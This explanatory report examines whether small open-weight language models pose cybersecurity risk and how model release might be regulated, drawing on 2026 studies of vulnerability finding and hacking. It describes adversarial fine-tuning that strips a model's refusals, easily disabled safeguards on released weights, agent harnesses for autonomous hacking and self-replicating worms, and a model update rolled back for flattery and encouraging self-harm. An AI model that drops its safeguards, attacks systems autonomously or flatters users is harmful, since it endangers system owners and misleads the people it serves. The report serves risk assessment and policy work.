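# Cybersecurity risk from small open-weight language models and the regulation of model release

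## What is a small open-weight model, and what does releasing one change?

A language model is an AI system that generates text and computer code. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's service. Both kinds can do some computer security work, such as looking for flaws in software, and people can use the same skill to break into other people's systems. Governments have begun to write rules for AI partly because of this danger. Puri (2026) observes in *Small models, big threats*, a position paper from the research organisation RAND, that most concrete policies so far are based on computing power. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, singles out models whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point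 operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). This kind of legal cutoff is called a compute threshold.

Such a line makes sense if only frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given date, pose a serious hacking threat. Researchers now dispute that claim, though earlier evidence supported it. Nordio and Lotto (2026), in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks*, recall that early studies found only the largest closed models could carry out multi-step attacks unaided, so cost and controlled access worked as a natural safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies, has likewise stated that the size of the threat depends on how capable an AI agent is at finding and exploiting flaws. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, argue that small open models had "previously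 been dismissed" as too weak by mistake. They are responding partly to OpenAI's worst-case test of its own open model, which Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

The right rules on release depend on whether small models can do serious harm. If they can't, a government can monitor only the few companies that can afford enormous training runs. Otherwise, it also has to consider models trained with less compute, and it couldn't undo a mistake about one of them because nobody can take back published weights. Restricting small models would also burden the many people who use them for ordinary work.

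The two sides often have different models in mind. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe says he is more worried about the open model than about Anthropic's closed Mythos, because attackers can now run long hacking tasks in private. But that open model runs on eight H200s, which are expensive data-centre cards. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, takes a middle position, arguing that attackers cannot simply ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign, but that expert users work faster with one. Its examples come from the Kimi family, whose recent models are even larger than Saxe's example. Neither argument is much evidence about the risk from a model that fits in a desktop computer.

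### Parameters, memory and hardware

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights (the terms are interchangeable here). Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text well. This is the expensive part of making a model, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the result without paying for the training.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, which also come with their training data and code. Most open-weight models are not fully open-source because their data or training methods stay proprietary (*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The missing material matters to a scientist who wants to reproduce a model from scratch, but it matters much less for misuse, because running and changing a model takes little more than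 the weights. People usually change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. A company might fine-tune a model on its own documents, while someone else might do it to strip out trained refusals or add a harmful skill.

To run at a useful speed, a model has to sit in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does the arithmetic. Memory therefore largely decides who can run what, and the calculation is short: multiply the number of parameters by the bits that each one occupies, and divide by eight to get bytes. Developers commonly store parameters as 16-bit numbers. For a model of 30 billion parameters that gives

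30 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 60 billion bytes, or 60 gigabytes (GB).

No ordinary gaming card holds that much, since the best consumer cards have 24 or 32 GB of memory. A single data-centre card with 80 GB, such as the larger version of Nvidia's A100, is enough.

Quantisation changes the answer. It means storing each parameter with fewer bits, in effect rounding it. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the software usually handles parameters in small blocks, records one scale for the block, and rounds each parameter to the nearest of 16 steps on that scale. The model loses some accuracy. In exchange its memory falls to a quarter:

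30 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 15 billion bytes, or 15 GB.

That fits on a 24 GB consumer card, with some room left for the memory the model needs to keep track of a long text. Real files are somewhat larger than the formula gives, because the scales take up space and developers often leave parts of the model at higher precision. For example, the site Local AI Master puts Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with 1 trillion parameters, at about 2,000 GB in 16-bit form and 520 GB at 4 bits. The formula gives 2,000 GB and 500 GB.

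A model's active parameter count can also mislead readers about the hardware it needs. Many large models consist of hundreds of sub-networks, only a few of which process any given word, and the active parameters are the ones in use for that word. ThakiCloud's technical note *Kimi K2.6* gives 32 billion active parameters out of the model's trillion. Each word takes about as much computation as it would in an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model, but all trillion parameters still have to be in memory. Kimi K2.6 therefore needs about thirty times as much memory as the desktop-sized model that "32B active" might suggest.

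| Total parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | one consumer card |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | one 80 GB data-centre card |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | a server with about eight data-centre cards |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | several linked servers |

### Three groups of models

The first group is closed frontier models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable models. Their parameter counts are secret and hardly matter to users, because the company supplies the hardware as well as the model.

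Large open-weight models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more and need several data-centre GPUs. One example is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The developer's description, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, and the weights are free to download. According to Thunder Compute, a company that rents out GPUs, the model takes up about 1,560 GB even in its native 4-bit format. Holding the weights in GPU memory therefore takes twenty 80 GB cards, and processing text needs further memory. Thunder Compute advises most teams to use a hosted service rather than run the model themselves.

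Small open-weight models run on a single GPU. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.6-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on one A100 data-centre card. Stored at 4 bits each, its 27 billion parameters take up about 13.5 GB, which would also fit on a good consumer card. Nordio and Lotto used two smaller models from Google's Gemma 4 family that need less than 6 GB at 4 bits and so can run on an ordinary laptop.

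"Small" has no sharp cutoff. Puri sets the limit at 30 billion parameters, but if "small" means able to run on a single GPU, a 120-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter would also qualify, provided the GPU is a data-centre card. The cutoff has also moved over time. Nordio and Lotto point out that GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, counted as large in 2019. Many models now called small are bigger. When reading any result, it therefore helps to check which GPU the model ran on and at how many bits.

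"Open" and "small" remain very different categories despite this blurring. Kimi K3 has roughly a hundred times as many parameters as Qwen3.6-27B. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others, so they warned against judging them all as one category. The large open models are also closer in ability to the closed frontier than to the small open models. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported in July 2026 that K3 ranked fourth in the world on a general index of model ability, a little behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's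 AI Security Institute (AISI), put this lag at 4 to 7 months for hacking skills. That figure describes the leading open models, which are large, and doesn't measure how far behind a single-GPU model is.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Every request to a closed model passes through servers that its developer controls. The developer can check who its customers are, watch for signs of misuse and add filters. It can also close accounts, and Puri mentions that OpenAI has shut down several whose owners were using its models for cyberattacks. These controls don't work on a copy of an open-weight model running on someone else's computer, because the developer never sees the requests. The developer can release filters with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call them trivial for the user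 to switch off.

Releasing a model's weights also takes away the developer's ability to fix the model for every user. Safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm, tend to have flaws that are discovered only in use. When a closed model has such a flaw, the developer can fix it on its own servers, and every user then gets the corrected version. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version too, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it.

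A developer's last resort is to withdraw a model, and Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to show how publishing weights limits this option. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had published and which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer can make such a model harder to find by no longer distributing it, but existing copies keep working and people can share them. The licence terms still apply, but they may not prevent prohibited uses. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open models although the licence forbade it.

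Much of what people value in open models comes from developers' loss of control over them. The benefits AISI lists include users being able to keep their data on their own systems and build on a model that no provider can alter or retire. Casper and colleagues add independent safety research, which the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made possible on a system near the frontier. Some of these benefits would be lost if developers could revoke a release.

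The contrast with closed models is also less sharp in practice. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has found attackers using both cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to closed ones, so some attackers get around a closed developer's checks. Releasing a large open model also leaves other companies with some control over its use. Few people own a cluster, and those who rent one or use a hosting service depend on a company that could in principle notice misuse and refuse them, though Saxe expects a black market in hosted models to weaken that check. A small model can run on the user's own computer without any such company. In that respect, releasing a small model gives up more control than releasing a large one, though the small model can do less.

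A language model only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and information and carries out the commands it writes. Guan and colleagues argue that testers have underrated small models by pairing them with simple harnesses. If they are right, a test before release only shows what a model can do with the harnesses used at the time, and the model can become more capable as harnesses improve. Because the weights stay in circulation, a model that its developer correctly judged harmless at release might no longer be harmless a year later.

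### What an attack on a network requires

How capable a model must be to be dangerous depends on what attackers have to do. An attacker normally surveys the target from outside, gains access to one machine, obtains higher privileges there, and moves on to other machines in the network. The attacker may then steal data, lock files for ransom, or stay hidden to spy. Researchers test attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. An attack on one of AISI's ranges takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

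A model can be useful to criminals without carrying out every step of an attack. Criminals already divide the work, so that one group gains access and another exploits it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports that the median time for this hand-over fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

Many of these stages depend on a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to gain access or control. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has had no days to fix. After public disclosure it becomes a known vulnerability, usually with a correction (a patch) that owners of the software have to install. Finding a zero-day in well-tested software can take rare skill. Using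 a known flaw takes less, and the flaw can remain usable long after a patch is released. Guan and colleagues note that the WannaCry worm, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, spread through a flaw for which a patch had been available for months.

Patching is still slow. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fully fix them was 43 days. It took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and wrongly set permissions in suppliers' cloud accounts.

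Attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data and 32% of the intrusions in Mandiant's. Misused passwords and other credentials were the entry point in another 13% of Verizon's breaches, but they played a part at some stage in 39%, according to Passwork, a password-management company that summarised the full study. Exploits were less common in cloud intrusions, where they were the entry point in 6% of cases, compared with 16% for stolen credentials and 23% for deception over the phone, according to SecurityWeek's report on Mandiant's figures.

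Kutscher judges that the vast majority of successful intrusions still come from basic human and systemic failures, but also puts the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at minus seven days. On average, then, attackers start using a flaw a week before a patch exists, so zero-days are not rare. The figure is an average over vulnerabilities, though, and doesn't measure the number of victims. A flaw that spies used against one ministry can lower it as much as one that criminals used against thousands of firms. Once a zero-day becomes public, it is a known flaw, and attackers can keep using it against anyone who hasn't patched.

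Much of Guan and colleagues' case rests on the claim that most real attacks need only a model that can apply public information to the target machine, although public discussion has focused on whether models can discover zero-days. Applying public information requires a less capable model, but experiments are needed to show how much less capable, since the model still has to choose the right vulnerability and keep track of its progress over many steps.

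It also complicates any estimate of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools and models. If the flaws are public, programs for exploiting them often are too. Martin reports that the NCSC saw only familiar weaknesses in the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026, and that it judged that the software that agents were using gave a typical attacker nothing he could not already get. The agency said the change was that attacks came faster, cost less and continued without pause.

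## Why were small open models thought too weak to matter?

People who consider small open models harmless may mean that these models cannot do serious harm, that they add little to what attackers already have, or that they lag far enough behind the most capable models to give defenders time to prepare. One of these claims can be true while the others are false, and each would take different evidence to refute.

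A single realistic attack would refute the claim that small models cannot do serious harm. In that attack, a model running on one GPU would have to get through several stages on ordinary machines with little human help. A failed test is much weaker evidence for the claim, because the same model might succeed with a better harness or further training.

Such an attack still wouldn't show that small models add much risk, since the attacker might have done the same with an ordinary hacking program or a larger open model. To find out, researchers must compare attackers who have the small model with similar attackers who have only those other tools. If those with the small model break into more systems, or do so faster or more cheaply, the claim that it adds little risk is wrong.

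The claim that defenders will have time to prepare fails if preparing takes longer than small models take to catch up. Most published estimates, like AISI's, cover only how long catching up takes, and only for the leading open models. Casper and colleagues put the general lag at 6 to 12 months, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, puts it at less than a year. Small models presumably trail by more, and neither figure shows whether defenders would use the time.

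### OpenAI's worst-case test

The most careful evidence that open models were weak at hacking came from OpenAI in August 2025, when it released its gpt-oss models. Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests. Refusal rates are of little use when anyone can train the refusals away, so Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before its release. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, who could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

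The study used gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a single data-centre GPU. It did not repeat the work on the 20-billion-parameter version, which fits on a consumer GPU.

The team trained gpt-oss mainly with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. The tasks were 264 problems from capture-the-flag contests, where players break into a prepared program or computer to find a hidden piece of text. The model could run commands and browse the web, although the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions. They also made a version that no longer refused harmful requests, but this didn't help with hacking because the original model had never refused the hacking tasks.

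For the final test, the researchers had set aside professional-level contest problems and five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. The extra training raised the model's score on the professional problems by less than the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3, which was then among OpenAI's most capable closed models. Every model, including o3, scored zero on the cyber ranges unless it received hints.

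Other ways of improving the model's performance added at most four percentage points. The team also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional set. Wallace and colleagues thought this might be practical for someone searching published source code for flaws on their own computers. On a live network, so many attempts would probably deter an attacker who wanted to stay hidden.

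OpenAI had already judged o3 to be well below "High", its threshold for models that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. If gpt-oss couldn't match o3 even after hostile training, it was below that threshold too, and this result contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The result is good evidence of what gpt-oss could do in mid-2025, but weaker evidence of how much its release added beyond what other open models could already do, because the hacking tests compared gpt-oss only with o3. The comparison with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models covered only biology.

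Wallace and colleagues were more cautious than the release decision might suggest. They acknowledged that their harness was simple and that their training problems included no real zero-days, and warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, "even small-scale open-source models" might reach the High level.

### What small models did badly

Most of the failures Wallace and colleagues saw had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long commands would take, gave up on promising approaches and guessed at answers. 74% of the time, it didn't try to use its web browser, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

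Guan and colleagues describe further weaknesses in models that run on a single GPU. In long tasks, these models repeat attacks that have already failed, lose passwords they found earlier, or mix up their connections to different machines. They also have little specialist knowledge, so a model may identify a badly configured web server but be unable to exploit it. Their code is unreliable and sometimes contains syntax errors. These mistakes compound over a long attack. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time and cannot recover from errors would complete 20 steps in a row only about 12% of the time.

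Guan and colleagues think missing knowledge explains most of the poor scores in earlier tests. A harness can supply some of that knowledge while the model works, as they tried to show by building a worm around a single-GPU model. They also cite an experiment in which Wei and colleagues improved a 32-billion-parameter model's performance by more than 40% with eight GPU-hours on data-centre cards. OpenAI got only small gains from gpt-oss with far greater resources, probably because the model had already been trained extensively to use tools and work through long tasks, and so had less left to gain.

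The same researchers cite four works as having dismissed small models, which overstates what at least two of them found. One is the gpt-oss study, which includes a warning about small models. Another is Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, which covered 18 models, including open ones with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters and closed ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. None of the models, closed or open, crossed the laboratory's early-warning line for hacking, so that result was not specific to small models. Some reasoning models did cross the early-warning line for self-replication.

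Guan and colleagues elsewhere describe the third work, by Rodriguez and colleagues, as a test of frontier models. The fourth, RepliBench by Black and colleagues, tests whether AI agents can copy themselves. The low opinion of small models therefore seems to have rested partly on the inference that if the best closed models failed these tests, smaller ones would too. This was reasonable in 2025, but it no longer holds once frontier models begin to pass.

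### Comparing a model with what already exists

A capable model may add little risk if equally capable ones are already available. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk and set out six steps for doing so. They worked through the automated search for software vulnerabilities as an example:

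1. Identify the threat and the attacker. Here the attacker could be anyone from a lone hacker to a state.
2. Establish the risk without open models. Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws.
3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools, pay outsiders to report flaws, and arrange their systems in layers so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded in automating the search with one. They also doubted that the developer of a closed model could reliably tell a criminal's search from a legitimate one.
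5. Ask how easily defenders can respond. They can use language models too, and they have better access to their own systems.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models won't greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. They applied the same steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, from scams to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. They wrote that an incomplete study could still be correct, but could not show on its own that open models increase the risk.

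The framework is useful because it requires people to state what they are comparing. But its conclusion about hacking covered only finding flaws, and Kapoor and colleagues noted that creating malware would need a separate analysis. Verizon's figures on slow patching also cast doubt on the assumption that defenders will invest. And in early 2024 there had been little time for evidence of misuse to accumulate. Özcan and colleagues caution against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety.

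Meta made a comparison of this kind for Code World Model, a model for writing and analysing software that it released in September 2025. Meta's *CWM* (2025) reports that the model has 32 billion parameters and that a quantised version runs on one 80 GB H100, a data-centre card. At 4 bits it would also fit on a good consumer card. Meta's safety assessment, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), compares it with three larger open models. Each model had ten attempts at every practical challenge, with 15 minutes per attempt, and passed if any attempt succeeded.

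| Test | Code World Model (32B) | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder (480B) | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on hacking, correct | 63.6% | 61.4% | 69.0% | 70.5% |
| Professional contest problems solved, of 40 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Practice machines fully taken over, of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average share of steps completed on those machines | 41.0% | 41.9% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
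| Exploits written for compiled programs, of 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Meta concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to increase cybersecurity risk meaningfully beyond what existing open models posed. The figures support this on ability alone. None of the four models could take over a practice machine, even though the testers gave them detailed information about the target and the answer to any step they failed. Meta saw similar faults in all four when they tried to write exploits, so these faults were evidently not limited to small models. The models struggled with sequences of several steps, guessed when they should have used debugging tools, and could not go beyond widely documented techniques.

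But the table also shows that a 32-billion-parameter model solved as many contest problems as one fifteen times its size. Forty problems are too few to reveal small differences between models, and the smaller model did worse on the practice machines. Even so, if a desktop computer can do roughly what used to take several data-centre cards, more people can do it in private, and comparing test scores doesn't capture that added risk.

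The scores may also be too low. Meta did not try malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a typical misuser would not be an expert in developing language models. The models had only basic tools, and some gave general advice instead of attempting the task, perhaps because of their safety training. Meta acknowledged all of this and also noted that the tests did not reproduce a company network with active defences.

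### The rising baseline

Wallace and colleagues used o3 as the baseline for judging gpt-oss in August 2025. By the end of September, gpt-oss-120b was one of the baselines for Meta's Code World Model. No harm followed, since Meta's model was no stronger overall than those already available. The main weakness of judging releases by marginal risk is that a series of models, each slightly stronger than the last, can add up to a large increase in risk even if each release adds little.

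Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 5% to the existing risk. Ten successive releases that each add 5% would all pass, but together they would raise the risk by about 63%, because 1.05<sup>10</sup> is about 1.63. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, and the 2026 edition repeats the concern. Wallace and colleagues also raised it and recommended that developers consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

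The usual reply is that marginal risk can still be a useful measure if companies or regulators first set a limit on total risk and keep it fixed. If the limit in the example were 30% above the starting level, the sixth release would be the first to fail, even though it added no more than the others.

A fixed limit does prevent a gradual rise in total risk, but it is hard to apply because nobody can measure the total risk from hacking that precisely. Refusing the sixth model would also leave the first five in circulation, and a developer elsewhere might release something similar anyway. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the same ability can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on how well society can withstand attacks when the model is released. They propose that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend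 has changed what they can safely release.

That framework, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese model developer Z.AI, still treats weaker models leniently, recommending simplified testing and industry self-governance for releases "well below the frontier". One reason for leniency is evidence, cited by Tse and colleagues, that removing a model's safeguards unlocks more dangerous ability in larger models than in smaller ones. However, they also observe that running and modifying the largest open models takes considerable money and skill, which limits their misuse mainly to well-resourced groups; small models don't have this barrier.

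Measuring a model's distance from the frontier also uses a rising baseline, so a small model could outperform 2025's o3 and still count as well below the frontier. The framework does set fixed limits on dangerous abilities, but simplified testing is less likely to show that a small model has crossed one.

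## Can small models find security flaws in software?

Reading source code for flaws should suit a small model better than breaking into a network, because it doesn't require keeping track of a long attack, which is where small models made many of their mistakes. Several groups published results in 2026, and they disagree about how well small models can find flaws.

The disagreement began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that it offered only to selected organisations. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic sells access to its models, so it benefits from a reputation for unmatched ability. Outsiders could check little of the claim at the time, because the software's maintainers had fully patched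 fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic kept the rest secret.

Two of the flaws that Anthropic did describe became the usual test cases. The first was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used mainly on servers. Part of its file-sharing software copied incoming data into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that the data would fit. This common type of error, called a buffer overflow, let an attacker take full control of the machine. The second was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system known for its security. It let an attacker crash a machine remotely, but only if two conditions that seem to contradict each other were both true, which made it much harder to notice.

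### Recognising a flaw in a chosen passage

Within two days AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing security flaws, reported that far cheaper models could spot the same errors. Fort, who founded AISLE, explains in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the company extracted the function (a named block of a program that does one job) containing each flaw. Each of eight models received the function and some background in a single request, and could not run code or see the rest of the program. AISLE later gave most of the models the repaired FreeBSD function to see whether they would call it safe.

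| Model | Type | Found FreeBSD flaw | AISLE's grade on OpenBSD flaw | False alarms on repaired FreeBSD code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | small, consumer card | yes | C | 3 of 3 runs |
| Qwen3 32B | small, consumer card | yes | F | 1 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | small, consumer card | yes | B+ | 1 of 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | small, data-centre card | yes | A+ | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | large open | yes | A− | 3 of 3 |
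| DeepSeek R1 | large open | yes | B− | 3 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | size not given | yes | D | 2 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | closed | yes | C+ | not tested |

All eight models flagged the FreeBSD flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, which AISLE advertised as having only 3.6 billion active parameters, though it has 20 billion in total. Results varied much more on the OpenBSD flaw. Only gpt-oss-120b explained it fully, while Qwen3 32B described the code as robust. None of the three models that fit on a consumer graphics card identified how the flaw arose, though Gemma identified where the program would crash.

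AISLE tested the repaired code only after a reader pointed out that gpt-oss-20b still reported a flaw in it. Across the six models that had three runs each, 12 of 18 runs ended in a false alarm. That makes the score of eight out of eight on the flawed code less impressive, since a model that called every function flawed would also have passed. The models did name the right error, though, and most worked out roughly how much data would fit, so they weren't flagging the code blindly.

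A more basic objection is that AISLE had already done the hard part by choosing the passage. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone paid to test systems by trying to break into them), points out that the request about OpenBSD directed the models to the faulty arithmetic. The essay adds that Anthropic itself had called the FreeBSD flaw relatively straightforward, and that commentators cited the study as evidence for much more than it showed. One of them was the security writer Bruce Schneier, who apparently also advises AISLE.

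Fort had conceded much of this in the original post, calling the scores an upper bound on what the models would manage in an unaided search. He argues that a good harness would narrow the search before the model saw any code, so the test resembled one stage of a real system. His argument depends on how well a cheap system can narrow the search.

### Searching whole files and whole systems

Anthropic's own search had started from complete projects. Mythos ranked the files by how likely they were to contain flaws, then worked through them and ran the software to test for suspected flaws. Carlini and colleagues put the cost of about a thousand such runs on OpenBSD at just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

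Ten days after the announcement, the company Semgrep ran a test that fell between Anthropic's search and AISLE's. *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports that Semgrep gave five models the whole file containing each flaw, and then only the function, with eight runs per model for each task. Three of the models were closed, and Semgrep classed the other two, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3.6-Plus, as open-source. The table shows how many of the eight runs produced a main finding that was at least partly correct.

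| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

Only 3 of 80 runs on whole files succeeded even by this lenient measure, compared with 66 of 80 on single functions. (For DeepSeek on the FreeBSD function, the table uses Semgrep's run-by-run results, which differ from its text.) The penetration tester's essay is therefore wrong that the models still mostly failed once they were shown the function. They rarely gave a complete explanation, but they usually identified roughly what was wrong.

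The result supports the objection to AISLE's first study, but it is weak evidence about the effect of model size, since Semgrep tested no small model and some of the best closed models available at the time also did badly. Eight runs is also too few to rule out occasional success, because a model that found the flaw in 5% of its runs would miss it in all eight about two thirds of the time (0.95<sup>8</sup> is about 0.66). Semgrep also had a commercial interest, since it sells code-scanning tools and concluded that models work best when conventional software first picks out the suspicious places. In June its *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reported that GLM 5.2, a large open model, beat Claude Code at finding one kind of access-control flaw, and that Semgrep's own product beat both.

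Fort reports in *System Over Model* that AISLE then built a simple scanner and ran it on the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. The scanner examines each file separately and then reviews its own findings. The scan took ten hours, and all of AISLE's work for the study, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100.

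Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review. AISLE used people and stronger AI tools to check the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones. It reported two errors in the same file-sharing software as the flaw Anthropic found. When the study came out, FreeBSD's maintainer had confirmed one of them and was fixing it. AISLE also reported a 26-year-old memory error in networking code, which FreeBSD's security team was still investigating, and several possible flaws in OpenBSD.

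These were new errors in heavily reviewed software, and nobody had told the scanner where to look. The model that found them, GPT-5.4 nano, was the smallest in OpenAI's range at the time, but it is closed and OpenAI has not published its size. AISLE tested open models only on single files that it already knew contained a flaw. On the file with Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw, gpt-oss-120b found the flaw in all three runs, gpt-oss-20b in two and Qwen3 32B in one. All three models also found the new networking error in at least two of three runs.

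That is much better than the closed frontier models managed on the same FreeBSD file in Semgrep's test, so the harness clearly helped. But it had an advantage, because AISLE had tuned it for memory errors and already knew about the flaw when testing it. The scanner reliably detected only a handful of the flaws that AISLE had earlier found in the encryption library OpenSSL, and Fort expects it would miss most of the company's more complex discoveries. The three FreeBSD security advisories credited to AISLE later that April don't establish whether small models can find such flaws either. *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* attributes them to the company's full commercial system without naming the models inside it.

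*System Over Model, Tested*, by the independent researcher clearbluejar, came closer to testing the claim about small models. clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 files of FreeBSD's network code, using gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B, which both fit on a consumer graphics card. (clearbluejar sells a course on such methods.) On the first attempt, neither model's final list included the known flaw. Gemma had reported a safety check that the code didn't contain, and gpt-oss-20b had identified the flaw in only one of three rounds of review.

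Repeated runs gave different results from the first ones. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further scans of the file, including five with a 4-bit copy on local hardware, and gpt-oss-20b kept it in 11 of 14 further reviews. A single run is evidently a poor guide to what a small model can do. Repetition did not fix the false alarms, however. When clearbluejar checked the 30 findings on Gemma's first list against the source code, only one was a real defect, and it was not the target flaw.

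### Why false alarms matter so much

A model that searches a whole program sees far more sound code than flawed code, so even a small rate of false alarms can bury the real findings. Suppose that a program has 100,000 functions, that 20 of them contain a real flaw, and that a model catches all 20. In AISLE's test on repaired code, the false-alarm rate was two thirds. At that rate the model would also flag

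99,980 × 2/3 ≈ 66,650 sound functions,

and only about one alarm in 3,300 would be real. If the rate were 1%, it would flag

99,980 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 sound functions,

and about one alarm in 51 would be real. At ten minutes per alarm, one person would need more than five years of full-time work to check the first list and about a month to check the second. For half of the alarms to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 0.02%, or one sound function in 5,000.

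The two-thirds figure may be too high for ordinary code. Repaired functions are unusually hard to judge because they look almost the same as the flawed ones, and AISLE's figure rests on a single function and includes large models. But ordinary code can also produce many false alarms. *Cyber-JEV* (2026), a study of models trained to sort code quickly, tested them on 1,924 sound functions that shared a file with a flawed one. After a simple form of training, a model flagged 94% of them. Better training cut this to 41.5%, which would still mean more than 41,000 false alarms in the example.

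AISLE's scanner did much better than that, as only hundreds of findings remained from the entire FreeBSD kernel. However, its tests with small open models don't show that those models would be as selective. The tests counted a run on repaired code as correct if the scanner didn't report the repaired flaw, whatever else it reported. In clearbluejar's test, Gemma produced 29 false findings in about 20,000 lines. At that rate, 7.5 million lines would yield almost 11,000. This estimate is rough because network code may produce more alarms than the rest of the kernel, but it suggests that replacing GPT-5.4 nano with a small open model could make the list far longer.

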